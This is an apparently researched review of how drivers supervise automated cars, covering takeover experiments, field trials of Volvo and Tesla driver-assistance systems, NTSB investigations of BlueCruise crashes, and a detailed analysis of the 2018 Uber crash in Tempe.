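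In the first experiment, the car braked for the obstacle by itself. The researchers had told the 30 participants to supervise the car but had given them little information about the system's limits, and they received no reminders to watch the road. Eleven looked away for more than eight seconds at a time, and one looked at the middle of the steering wheel for almost 40 seconds. Another was asleep when the car reached the obstacle. Only one driver took hold of the wheel and steered before the car began to brake.

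The other two experiments tested possible remedies. The car no longer braked for the obstacle or gave any warning, so the 76 drivers had to avoid it themselves. All got a reminder if they looked away too long, and some also got one if they took their hands off the wheel. The first 16 read a two-page manual about the system's limits. The other 60 had half an hour of training, which showed a video of a car failing to detect an obstacle and explained that the driver would have to brake or steer.

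| Instructions | Reminders | Obstacle | Drivers who crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Eyes on the road | Garbage bag | 5 of 16 |
| Training | Eyes on the road | Garbage bag | 4 of 15 |
| Training | Eyes on the road | Balloon car | 3 of 15 |
| Training | Eyes on the road, hands on the wheel | Garbage bag | 4 of 15 |
| Training | Eyes on the road, hands on the wheel | Balloon car | 5 of 15 |

In total, 21 of the 76 drivers (28 per cent) crashed. The reminders improved how people watched the road. Between 10 and 15 seconds before the obstacle, drivers who could get reminders looked ahead 93 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent in the first experiment. But crash rates did not differ significantly between the groups in the table.

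Some of these comparisons included too few drivers to be conclusive. Nine of the 30 drivers with the hands-on-wheel reminder crashed, against seven of the 30 trained drivers without it. Allowing for chance, the reminder's true effect could be anything from 16 fewer crashes per hundred drivers to 29 more. Reminders and training left many drivers in these experiments unprepared, but the results don't rule out a benefit.

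Experiencing an earlier failure did not prevent every later collision either. Halfway through the second experiment, the car drifted into the next lane, and 6 of the 16 drivers did nothing. Fifteen minutes later, 5 of the 16 hit the garbage bag.

### A mistaken expectation

A reminder to look at the road may help an inattentive driver, who doesn't notice the obstacle. It gives no new reason to act to a driver who sees the obstacle but expects the car to deal with it. In Endsley's terms, this second driver perceives the hazard and understands what it is, but wrongly predicts what will happen next.

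In Victor and colleagues' study, one driver said they had been about to steer around the bag but held back because they thought the car would do it. Of the 16 drivers who crashed after the training, 11 said they realised too late that they needed to act.

Waiting to see what the car will do is risky because even good automation may brake late. In the first experiment, the car started braking two seconds before it would have reached the obstacle. In the later experiments, a driver who waited until that point for the car to brake would have had less than two seconds to realise that it wasn't going to and steer. A longer record of smooth driving could make people more willing to wait, even though following a lead car well is little evidence that the system can detect a bag.

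*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) analysed the videos of the same 76 drivers in more detail. Those who crashed were generally later to show surprise, put their hands on the wheel, steer and brake. Some hit the obstacle without touching the wheel. The balloon car surprised drivers earlier than the smaller garbage bag did, but they did not start steering noticeably sooner, so noticing that something was wrong did not always lead to prompt action.

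Every driver who crashed reported high trust in the car. This fits the explanation, but the researchers asked about trust after the event, when drivers knew whether they had intervened. Someone who had just avoided the obstacle might well have remembered trusting the car less than they had.

Inattention also seems to have played a part. Among the trained drivers, about 6 of the 16 who crashed had looked away in the last five seconds, compared with 3 of the 44 who didn't crash. An earlier analysis cited by Pipkorn and colleagues found that 70 per cent of the drivers who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road during the preceding half-hour. A driver who trusts the car may look at the road less and wait longer before stepping in, so the two problems can have the same cause.

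Doing nothing is sometimes the right response. In *Do you trust me?*, participants spent a couple of hours in a Wizard-of-Oz car on public roads before encountering a box on a test track. Most let the car avoid the box by braking or steering. From the driver's seat, this might look much like the moments before a crash in Victor and colleagues' experiments. Drivers can choose correctly only if they know which hazards the car can handle.

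The 28 per cent figure is not an estimate of how often drivers would crash on real roads. Participants knew they were in an experiment, had experimenters in the car with them, and could see that the stationary car was a balloon. Some who hit the garbage bag said it probably wouldn't have been dangerous. Victor and colleagues also had no group that met the obstacle while driving manually or after a shorter period of automation, so they couldn't tell how much of the problem came from 30 minutes of automation.

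### Takeovers on public roads

Researchers can't stage emergencies for volunteers on a public motorway, so road studies mostly test non-urgent takeovers. Eriksson and colleagues compared 12 people driving a Tesla Model S on two English motorways with 26 people in a static simulator. Every 30 to 45 seconds, a voice asked the driver to switch the automation on or off. The researchers told drivers to comply only when they felt it was safe.

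| Takeover time | Simulator | Motorway |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest | 1.97 s | 1.21 s |
| Median | 4.56 s | 3.08 s |
| Slowest | 25.75 s | 15.41 s |

Drivers took back control about 1.5 seconds faster on the road than in the simulator. The researchers attribute most of the difference to the driving environment, since earlier comparisons of other tasks had found similar gaps, and suggest that a greater sense of risk on the road may contribute. But the simulator drivers had to find a button on a touchscreen, while the Tesla drivers could press the brake, turn the wheel or push a lever beside it. The Tesla drivers also had extra driver training and experience with driver-assistance systems. The experiment can't separate these advantages from the effect of being on a real road.

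Eriksson and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.97 between takeover times in the two settings, which they take as strong evidence of relative validity. But different people drove in the two settings, and the researchers sorted both sets of times from fastest to slowest before comparing them. Two sorted lists will usually correlate strongly if both have many moderate values and a few very long ones. The result therefore shows that the spread of times had a similar shape in both settings, but not that a factor such as a tablet game or an hour of automation would have the same effect in both.

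The slow responses matter more for safety. Even on the motorway, with the automation running for less than a minute at a time, one takeover took more than 15 seconds. This delay may be harmless when a driver can choose a convenient moment, but not in an emergency. In a separate simulator experiment, Eriksson and Stanton found that takeover times were longer and more varied when drivers had another task to do.

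Professional test drivers can be much faster. Eriksson and colleagues cite a 2015 Google report in which the company's test drivers took an average of 0.84 seconds to respond to 272 failures of self-driving prototypes on public roads. These drivers were trained and were supposed to be watching the road throughout, so their times are a poor guide to how quickly someone watching a film would respond. The average also includes only failures that drivers responded to, so it can't be used to estimate how often they might miss one.

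Drivers seem to steady their driving quickly after an unhurried takeover. According to Pipkorn and colleagues, Naujoks and others found that drivers on German motorways took back control safely and were driving steadily again within five seconds. Some simulator drivers had needed up to 40 seconds. But the road drivers had no hazard to avoid, so being in a real car may not fully explain the difference.

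Drivers can drive steadily before their attention has returned to normal. In other road research, Pipkorn and colleagues found that drivers needed at least 15 seconds before they watched the road ahead as much as they did in normal manual driving. This fits the simulator evidence that people can control the car before they are fully aware of the traffic.

In *Driver response to take-over requests in real traffic*, Pipkorn, Tivesten and colleagues found that all participants switched off the automation within ten seconds of the request. The order in which they looked up, reached for the wheel and pressed the controls varied. Their response was more closely related to where they were looking when the request came than to how many requests they had already had. Drivers who are already looking at the road can respond sooner, but this advantage disappears in experiments that keep everyone looking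 at a tablet.

### Requests, and how early they come

The results differ most between drivers who got no request to take back control and drivers who got one before the hazard came into view. The table includes the Marseille simulator experiment for comparison.

| Request | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None, and the car did not avoid the obstacle | Test track, after 30 minutes of supervision | 21 of 76 drivers crashed |
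| As the hazard appeared, 8.3 seconds before a collision | Static simulator, after 5 to 60 minutes of a film | 14 of 102 drives ended in a crash |
| Before the hazard appeared, 9 to 11 seconds before reaching it | Test track, after 4.5 or 14 minutes of a tablet game | No crashes in 34 runs |
| 18 seconds before a possible collision, compared with 9 | Wizard-of-Oz experiment | Safer responses with the earlier request |
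| With no hazard ahead | Public motorways | Median takeover time of 3.08 seconds, slowest 15.41 |

These studies also differed in the difficulty of the hazard, the driver's task and how long the car had been driving itself, so the table can't show how many crashes a takeover request would prevent. The simulator experiment by Gallouin and colleagues made a cleaner comparison and found that a request roughly halved crashes among drivers who were watching the road.

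A car can issue an early request only for a problem it can predict. The traffic-jam pilot could detect that the lead car was exceeding its speed limit, and a good map shows where the motorway ends. The system could not detect the garbage bag, so it could not have issued a request for it at 18 seconds or at any other time.

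## Weeks and months of use: adaptation and loss of skill

Most of the drivers described so far used the automation during a single study visit. People who use such a car for weeks or months get practice at taking over, but they also learn how rarely they have to.

### Five commutes in a simulator

In *A Longitudinal Simulator Study to Explore Drivers' Behaviour*, Large, Burnett and colleagues had 49 people make the same simulated commute in Nottingham on five consecutive days. Each trip took about half an hour. Participants drove by hand for five minutes, let a Level 3 car drive for about 20 minutes on a dual carriageway, and then drove the last few minutes into town. They could bring anything they might want to use on the way.

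On most days, drivers got a 60-second warning to prepare for the handover, then a takeover request ten seconds before it. On the fourth day, bad weather caused an emergency, and drivers got only the ten-second request, with an urgent alarm.

More than 80 per cent of the drivers used their phones, up to a quarter read something on paper, and a few slept. Drivers mostly kept to the same activities during the week but became more absorbed in them. On the first day they looked at the road for about a third of the automated period, and by the fifth day for less than a fifth. Their trust in the car started at 5.4 out of 7 and generally rose, even after the emergency. The car had warned them and nothing bad had followed, so they may have taken the emergency as evidence that the system worked.

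Drivers' steering improved over the same five days. On the first day, they drifted more than two metres to the left on average within three seconds of taking over, and typically had not returned to their lane after ten seconds. On the second and third days, they needed about eight seconds to return. On the last two days, the average driver stayed in the lane throughout. Drivers strayed least after the emergency, which the researchers think is because the alarm made them more alert.

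Some of this improvement probably came from getting used to the simulator. The study had no comparison group that drove by hand all week, and drivers on German motorways had needed only about five seconds to drive steadily after a takeover. The researchers analysed only the fourth day's data on how soon drivers were ready, so the study doesn't show whether drivers responded sooner with practice.

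Practice did not make drivers check their mirrors, either. In the emergency, half the drivers received an instruction to check for hazards before resuming control, and 36 per cent of them looked in the side mirrors. The other half were told only to resume control, and about 4 per cent of them checked the left mirror and none checked the right. There was little traffic and no need to change lane, so failing to check did no harm here. The extra checks did not clearly improve the driving that followed.

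Drivers with a display of the sensors' condition looked up and had a hand on the wheel 2.1 seconds sooner in the emergency than drivers without one, but they checked their mirrors no more often.

### A month with a borrowed Volvo

Field trials can follow people on their own journeys. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US road-safety research organisation, ran several with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In the largest, reported in *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), 29 Boston-area drivers borrowed Volvo S90s for four weeks. The cars had Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel.

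Volvo dealers updated the software twice during the trial, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups. The first update kept the automated steering active in more places, and the second made the warnings to hold the wheel more insistent. The third group also drove more on motorways, and their training put more emphasis on the system's benefits.

The table compares the first two weeks with the last two. "Distracted" means doing something that occupies the eyes and hands, such as handling a phone, using the car's screen, eating or grooming.

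| Group | Hours with Pilot Assist | Time distracted, driving by hand | Time distracted, Pilot Assist | Both hands off, Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the updates (10 drivers) | 1.6, then 1.0 | 12.1%, then 16.8% | 5.7%, then 18.8% | 0.5%, then 6.2% |
| Between the updates (10 drivers) | 2.4, then 0.6 | 12.8%, then 9.6% | 7.4%, then 24.7% | 0.1%, then 0.0% |
| After the updates (9 drivers) | 18.0, then 7.9 | 15.2%, then 18.7% | 31.8%, then 33.7% | 1.5%, then 2.0% |

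The first two groups were at first less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, but ended up more distracted, as one would expect of people who gradually come to trust a system. The third group was distracted for about a third of the time from the start and changed little.

Given the hours in the table, the first two results are much weaker than they appear from the percentages. According to a correction in IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), which covered the first group, drivers were 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel after a month as at the beginning. In the 2024 analysis, however, the seventeenfold difference in odds is between Pilot Assist and manual driving in the last two weeks, while the odds with Pilot Assist rose nearly tenfold from the first half to the second. Either way, the 6.2 per cent is of a single hour,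 which amounts to less than four minutes across ten people. The second group's rise in distraction came almost entirely from eating, grooming and similar activities, which took up about nine minutes in all, and much of that time could have come from one driver.

A month with the car therefore involved much less than a month of automated driving. In the footage analysed, which excluded slow roads and recordings too dark to read, drivers in the first two groups used Pilot Assist for an average of 16 to 18 minutes each. The Nottingham commuters used automation for longer than that on their first day. The third group averaged nearly three hours each, so its results are more reliable, and they show that distraction was high but not rising.

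Drivers also chose when to switch Pilot Assist on. If they mostly used it on quiet stretches, where people are more likely to eat or pick up a phone anyway, the comparison with manual driving overstates the effect of the automation.

### How drivers learned to satisfy the reminders

Many Level 2 cars give reminders meant to prevent this kind of inattention. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) studied how 14 people new to partial automation responded to such reminders during a month with a Tesla Model 3. The drivers covered about 12,000 miles with Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, switched on.

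Autopilot used small turning forces on the steering wheel as a sign that the driver was paying attention. When it detected none, it showed an icon, a flashing blue light and a message to turn the wheel slightly. If the driver did not respond, the car began to beep within about 15 seconds. As a last resort, it sounded a continuous tone, slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

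Between the first and fourth weeks, first-stage reminders rose by 26 per cent, from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles, or about one every three miles. Reminders that escalated fell by 64 per cent, from 4.2 to 1.5 per 1,000 miles. In both weeks, drivers with no hands on the wheel took about 2.8 seconds to put one back, but in the fourth week they let go about a second sooner after the reminder ended. In the periods around first-stage reminders, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points, and the share spent looking away from the road and the car's display by 9 points.

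Drivers seem to have learned how long they could ignore the road before the car's alerts became annoying. In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), the institute's president, David Harkey, argued that people will nudge the wheel every few seconds if they learn from the car that this counts as paying attention.

Nudging the wheel was also a poor sign of attention. In about half of the first-stage reminders, the driver already had a hand on the wheel but had not moved it enough. Drivers then looked at the display to see what they had to do, so the share of time they looked at the road fell from 77 per cent before the reminder to 56 per cent during it.

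The lockout may have worked better. Drivers triggered 16 lockouts, nine in the first week and one in the fourth. But one person triggered 12 of the 16, so the decline may mostly reflect how that person adapted. Mueller and colleagues also examined only the reminders and the ten seconds before and after each one, so their analysis doesn't show how attention changed over whole journeys.

How the automation responds to steering can also shape drivers' habits. According to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024), drivers used to automation that switches off when they steer are less willing to steer or hold the wheel in difficult situations than drivers whose systems accept some manual steering.

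### Where Tesla drivers look

Owners who already know Autopilot can become inattentive without a long drive. For *Visual attention and steering wheel control*, researchers recorded 16 Tesla owners on free-flowing motorways to test whether inattention grew the longer Autopilot was on. Immediately after drivers switched it on, glances down and towards the central screen rose above 18 per cent, and the proportion of hands-free driving increased by 32 per cent. This sudden change looks more like a habit than the slow decline seen in vigilance experiments.

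*A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* analysed 290 occasions when drivers switched Autopilot off by choice in a non-critical situation. Drivers looked away from the road for longer at a time while Autopilot was on. The Free Press Journal quotes the study's finding that 22 per cent of glances down or towards the central screen lasted more than two seconds. A car at 110 km/h covers 61 metres in two seconds. According to Fleet Management Weekly, drivers did not make up for these glances by looking at the road for longer afterwards.

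The comparison was with manual driving just after Autopilot disengaged. People often take over because they are about to leave the motorway or change lane, when they would watch the road more closely anyway, so the timing may explain some of the difference. Since none of these takeovers was an emergency, the data also can't show how the longer glances affect crash risk.

### The BlueCruise crashes

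Crash investigations show what can happen when a driver looks away at the wrong moment. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), covers two crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on some roads while a camera checks where they are looking.

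On 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E travelling at 120 km/h hit a stationary car on a motorway in San Antonio, Texas, killing the stationary car's driver. Eight days later, another Mach-E hit a stationary car in Philadelphia and pushed it into a second one, killing the drivers of the two cars it
struck. That Mach-E was travelling at about 117 km/h in a work zone with a 72 km/h limit. Investigators found no record of braking or steering by the driver or the car before either impact.

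In both cases, a vehicle ahead of the Ford had just swerved around the obstacle. Researchers had staged much the same situation on the test track near Gothenburg, and more than a quarter of the drivers crashed.

The San Antonio driver kept looking at the car's infotainment screen, with only brief glances at the road. Each glance could reset the timer for the distraction alert, so the driver got no warning. The Philadelphia driver was probably using a phone. The camera system could not distinguish a driver watching the road from one looking at a phone held up in front of it. The NTSB had already judged monitoring through the steering wheel inadequate, as its *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* explains. These crashes show that camera monitoring can also fail to detect when a driver isn't watching the traffic.

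The NTSB concluded that both drivers had relied too much on the automation. In San Antonio, the recorded glances support this independently of the crash. The Philadelphia case is harder to interpret because the NTSB also blamed the driver's speed and alcohol, its effects possibly made worse by cannabis. A drunk driver might have hit the stationary cars even without automation.

Two crashes can't show how often such failures happen, or whether drivers become more likely to crash after months of use. The NTSB found that the federal regulator's crash data are probably incomplete, partly because carmakers may learn of crashes late. It called for stronger federal standards, mandatory recording of crash data and better driver monitoring, and asked Ford to change BlueCruise.

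### Do drivers lose their skills?

There is little direct evidence on whether years of automated driving make people worse at driving by hand. The field trials described here lasted a month at most, and the Volvo drivers did more than 60% of their recorded motorway driving themselves. A proper test would measure people's manual driving before they bought an automated car and again after it had done most of their driving for several years. It would also need a comparison group who kept driving by hand, since skills and reactions change with age.

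The nearest good evidence comes from airline pilots, who have worked with extensive automation for decades. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 of them in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots flew routine and unusual scenarios with different amounts of automation while the researchers graded them and asked what they were thinking about.

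The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, mostly without difficulty, even when they said they seldom practised. They had more frequent and more serious problems with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding which navigation step came next and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

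The pilots had kept their manual skills better than Bainbridge feared, but their difficulties fit her claim that unused knowledge fades. If drivers are similar, someone who has let the car drive on motorways for years may still steer smoothly but be slower to see that a lorry is about to pull out, or to judge whether a gap is large enough.

The comparison has limits. Casner and colleagues tested each pilot at only one point in their career, so the study can't show how well they had once done the tasks they found hard. Mind-wandering may have weakened their skills, or less capable pilots may have been more likely to stop following the flight. Airlines also check pilots regularly in simulators, while most drivers take no further test after getting their licence. Bainbridge's point about later generations of operators also applies to new drivers, who may never acquire the skills that older drivers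 could lose.

### Practice against complacency

As the week went on, the Nottingham drivers steered better after each takeover but watched the road less before it. Practice helps drivers after a takeover request, but watching the road less makes it harder for them to notice when the automation fails without warning.

Longer use could therefore improve takeovers in a Level 3 car that reliably alerts the driver to take over, but make a Level 2 driver more dangerous. The evidence for better takeovers is modest and consists mainly of steadier steering in simulators. The Marseille students crashed no less often on their second drive, although those who responded manoeuvred better. The evidence that drivers become inattentive is broader because it comes from several cars and from public roads, but the field trials did not measure how well those drivers responded to a hazard.

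How much practice helps also depends on what people practise. A commuter whose car hands back control at the same exit twice a day will make hundreds of takeovers a year, almost all of them expected. In the Nottingham study, drivers faced the emergency after only three routine takeovers, on the three previous days, and got the same ten-second request. An owner might go years without an emergency and then face one very different from the routine takeovers at the exit.

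Nor does a long run of trouble-free driving prove as much as it seems to. Suppose failures that require the driver to step in occur at random, at an average rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in T hours is:

P(no failures) = e^(−λT)

The drivers in Nottingham trusted the car after 20 minutes, but even a month of use at an hour a day gives a driver only 30 hours of evidence about how often it fails. If the car failed once every ten hours on average, about 5 per cent of drivers would still have a month without a failure, since e^(−3) ≈ 0.05. To rule out a failure rate of one per 1,000 hours with 95 per cent confidence, a driver would need 3,000 trouble-free hours, or more than eight years at an hour a day.

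As Bainbridge argued, people also get less practice when a system is reliable. If it failed once per 1,000 hours, someone who used it for an hour a day would experience a failure roughly every three years, too rarely to learn much from it.

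## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe

According to Uber's records, the operator of the test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe had already completed the same route 73 times with the automation on. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the fatal trip using the car's data, a camera facing the operator, and records from a video-streaming service.

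The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own experimental driving system. On the evening of 18 March 2018, it was on its second lap of an 18-kilometre test loop, with only the operator on board. At 9.58 pm, Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a dry, lit road, more than 100 metres from the nearest crosswalk. The car hit her at 63 km/h, and she died at the scene.

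Uber was developing the system to drive a fixed route by itself, a goal the NTSB describes as Level 4. But the operator's instructions were to watch the road, keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot just above the brake, and intervene in an emergency.

### The last six seconds

The system used radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. It detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 107 metres away. The table combines the car's data with video of the operator.

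| Time before impact | Speed | The driving system | The operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 6 s | 71 km/h | – | Looks down |
| 5.6 s | 71 km/h | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 s | 72 km/h | Unknown object, not moving | Looking down |
| 4.2 s | 72 km/h | Vehicle, not moving | Looking down |
| 3.9 s | 72 km/h | Vehicle, travelling along the next lane | Looking down |
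| 3.8–2.7 s | 72 km/h | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
| 2.6 s | 72 km/h | Bicycle, not moving | Looking down |
| 2.5 s | 72 km/h | Bicycle, travelling along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 s | 70 km/h | Unknown object partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 s | 70 km/h | Bicycle in the car's path; treats this as an emergency and suppresses braking for one second | Looking down |
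| About 1 s | – | Braking still suppressed | Looks up |
| 0.2 s | 65 km/h | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 s | 63 km/h | Disengages because the operator is steering | Starts to steer |
| 0.7 s after | 60 km/h | – | Brakes |

The system predicted an object's path from its recent positions and a goal that depended on its classification. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane, and it treated an unknown object as stationary. Each time the classification changed, the system discarded the earlier positions. It therefore predicted that a person walking steadily across the road would either stay where she was or travel along the next lane, and neither prediction put her in the car's path until the last moment.

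The system could predict the path of someone crossing away from a crosswalk only if it consistently classified them as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

Uber had also limited the system's deceleration to 7 m/s², building up no faster than 5 m/s³. If avoiding a collision required more than this, the software suppressed braking for a second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator time to take over. It didn't alert the operator during that second. If braking within the limits could not prevent the collision after that second, the software didn't brake hard to make the impact less severe. Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced the delay because a false alarm could make the car brake or swerve violently.

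The one second in which the system suppressed braking probably mattered less than its late detection of the emergency. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that if the system had started braking within its own limits 1.2 seconds before impact, the car would still have hit Herzberg at 50 to 55 km/h. Full braking from that moment could just have stopped the car in the remaining 22 metres, but the software was not allowed to brake that hard.

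The operator started steering 0.18 seconds after the alert, which is too soon to have been a response to it, since the fastest average in Zhang and colleagues' review was 0.69 seconds. She was probably responding to what she had seen when she looked up. She steered about a second after looking up and braked about 0.7 seconds later, which is not slow compared with the simulator experiments. Her response came too late because she looked up only a second before the impact.

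### A request answered and a failure missed

The operator had responded normally to an alert earlier on the same trip. Just over 19 minutes before the crash, the system signalled that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. She noted the event on a tablet and switched the automation back on after ten seconds. Her takeover time was about average for the experiments that Zhang and colleagues pooled.

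The NTSB doesn't say where she was looking when that alert sounded. But an account belonging to her had been streaming a television show since 9.16 pm, more than 20 minutes earlier, and continued until after the crash. She therefore answered a takeover request while the show was playing, but later missed a hazard that the car signalled only 0.2 seconds before impact, too late to help her.

The contrast between the two events fits the test-track results for drivers with and without a takeover request. The evidence is limited, because both events come from one trip and the second was more difficult, involving a pedestrian in the dark. A company that judged its operators by how quickly they answered alerts would have had no reason to worry about this operator.

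The car was moving on public roads for 31.5 minutes of the trip. The video shows that she spent 34 per cent of that time, or nearly 11 minutes, looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone before setting off.

In the last three minutes before the crash, the safety driver looked down 23 times. Seven of these glances lasted at least three seconds, and the longest lasted 6.9 seconds. The final glance began just before the system first detected Herzberg and lasted about five seconds. The car travelled roughly 100 metres in that time, and when the driver looked up, it was too late to stop.

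Someone who looks up every few seconds will still notice many hazards in time, which may be why a habit of looking away can continue through many uneventful trips. The operator's longest glance away from the road lasted 26.5 seconds and came on the first lap, on the same stretch where the crash later happened. She was only about 15 minutes into the trip, so the published figures don't show her attention steadily worsening.

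In every account given here, she was not watching the road, but it is less certain what she was looking at. She told investigators that her own phone was in her bag and that she had been using the tablet, but the tablet's records show no interaction at the time. Green, an expert witness on accidents, reports in *Death By Uber 4*, a critique of the investigation, that she said she was using a work messaging app. The phone was not visible on camera, and the streaming records show only that the programme was playing.

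### Could an attentive operator have stopped?

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The car was coming out of a curve under an overpass when the system first detected Herzberg. Drivers in a curve don't usually look outside their lane, so the investigators also considered the moment when the car reached the straight, 3.9 seconds and 243 feet (74 metres) before the impact.

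The other inputs to the calculation are the car's speed, 44 mph (71 km/h), and the deceleration that the police thought it could achieve on that road, 0.92 g:

v = 44 mph ≈ 19.7 m/s

a = 0.92 × 9.81 ≈ 9.0 m/s²

stopping distance = v²/2a ≈ 21.4 m

time available before braking = (74.1 − 21.4)/19.7 ≈ 2.7 s

The 2.7 seconds is calculated from the NTSB's inputs, but the NTSB's own figure is 1.9 seconds. The NTSB doesn't explain how it got that figure, but subtracting the 2.1 seconds it gives for stopping from the 3.9 seconds before impact produces nearly the same answer. That subtraction gives too low a figure because it assumes the car keeps moving at full speed while it brakes. A car braking steadily to a stop covers only half the distance it would at full speed.

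The margin measured from the first detection instead is about 4.3 seconds by distance and 3.5 seconds by the NTSB's figure. The next table starts from the end of the curve and shows how sensitive the outcome is to the time a driver takes to begin full braking.

| Time before full braking | Result |
|---|---|
| 1.5 s | Stops 23 m short |
| 1.9 s | Stops 15 m short |
| 2.5 s | Stops 3 m short |
| 3.0 s | Hits at 39 km/h |
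| 3.5 s | Hits at 62 km/h |

These results assume that the driver brakes as hard as the car allows from the first instant, which many people don't do. But even gentler braking would have delayed the car and given Herzberg more time to get out of its way.

The calculation also assumes that the driver could see Herzberg. Four days after the crash, at the same time of night, a police officer drove the car slowly towards a colleague who wore similar clothes and held a bicycle. The officer could see the colleague from 194 metres away, but was driving at only 8 km/h and knew that someone would be there. In the video from the car's forward cameras, Herzberg becomes visible only about two seconds before the impact, although investigators who visited the site at night found that people could see much better than the video suggests.

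Green argues that many or most drivers of ordinary cars would have hit Herzberg, who wore dark clothes, approached from the side and was crossing where drivers would not expect anyone. He thinks someone supervising automation would have done even worse, and concludes that the operator's looking away did not affect the outcome.

His argument has some weight, because many of the supervising drivers on the test track near Gothenburg crashed with about as little time to act. But most of them avoided the obstacle, and those who had just looked away did worse. An operator watching the road in Tempe might still have hit Herzberg, but the claim that it made no difference where the operator looked goes well beyond the evidence, and the NTSB's more cautious wording, "likely", is easier to defend.

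### Complacency and reliable systems

The NTSB called the operator's long periods of looking away a typical effect of automation complacency. It cited research on simulated industrial plants and air traffic control, studies of aviation crashes, and its own investigation of a passenger ship that ran aground. In this research, people in many kinds of work monitored automated systems poorly. They were less complacent when the task was simple and worse at detecting failures when failures were rare.

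A more reliable system can therefore have a worse supervisor and still be safer overall, because there are fewer failures to miss. Suppose, using invented figures, that a system fails once in 100 trips and the operator misses 10 per cent of the failures. One trip in 1,000 then has a failure that nobody catches. If engineers cut the failure rate to one in 1,000 trips and the operator now misses 40 per cent, the rate of uncaught failures falls to one in 2,500 trips. In this example, complacency would cancel the whole improvement only if the operator missed every failure.

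In a statement attached to the findings, Bruce Landsberg, then the NTSB's vice chairman, attributed the operator's behaviour to her 73 successful trips on the route. Green counts 72, because he thinks the crash happened on the 73rd. Either number would make the system feel dependable, but even if every trip carried a 4 per cent chance of a crash, about one operator in twenty would complete 73 trips without crashing (0.96^73 ≈ 0.05).

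Green objects that complacency is only a label. He argues that investigators infer the operator's state of mind from the crash and then use it to explain the crash. The idea of being out of the loop can lead to the same circular reasoning. In the Tempe case, however, the video shows poor monitoring throughout the trip, so the evidence of poor monitoring does not depend on the crash.

The video doesn't show why the operator monitored poorly. People also use phones in cars they drive by hand, and she had placed hers in the console before the trip began. To show that reliable automation had made her complacent, investigators would need to know whether she looked down more on later trips than on early ones. The NTSB found no evidence that Uber had examined any earlier video of her. The lack of this comparison also weakens Green's claim that dozens of uneventful laps made her behaviour inevitable.

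### The safeguards that Uber removed

When the operator began her training in 2017, each Uber test car carried two people. One sat behind the wheel and watched the road, while the other used a laptop to record anything unusual. In September and October, Uber gave both jobs to one person. It said that a new tablet had made recording easier, and that the change let it run more test cars. The operator had started out learning the laptop job, and Uber switched her to working alone on 25 October.

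The NTSB concluded that removing the second operator left one fewer person watching the road and gave the remaining operator more to do, including looking away from the road to use the tablet. A colleague in the next seat might also have reminded her of her duties. She probably wouldn't have watched a television show for long beside someone whose job was to note what happened on the drive.

Uber also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing one system's commands if both sent them.

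Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path to test what the factory system would have done. The simulated car braked 1.4 seconds before the original impact and avoided her in 17 of the 20. In the other three, it hit her at less than 16 km/h. These results may be optimistic, because Volvo was testing its own product and assumed the sensors worked perfectly. The system's specified speed range for pedestrians also ended at 69 km/h, slightly below the car's speed. But a British research centre repeated the scenario on a closed course with a dummy and got broadly similar results.

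Volvo's warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact. At the recorded speeds, and with the same braking figure as before, the operator would have had about 1.3 seconds to begin full braking, well under the average takeover time in experiments. Volvo's automatic braking would have been more useful than the warning to an operator looking at her phone.

A third safeguard, a camera facing the operator in every test car, was hardly used. Supervisors rarely looked at the footage, usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they identified 18 operators who had broken the rule against using phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Because supervisors checked so rarely, they probably missed others. Uber therefore knew before the crash that some operators used their phones, and the NTSB found that the company had not taken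 the risk of complacency seriously enough.

The NTSB lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber test cars in automated mode. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the Uber car. In one of the others, the operator took control to avoid an oncoming vehicle and steered into a parked car. None of these descriptions suggests that operators were looking away from the road, so counting crashes would not have revealed that problem.

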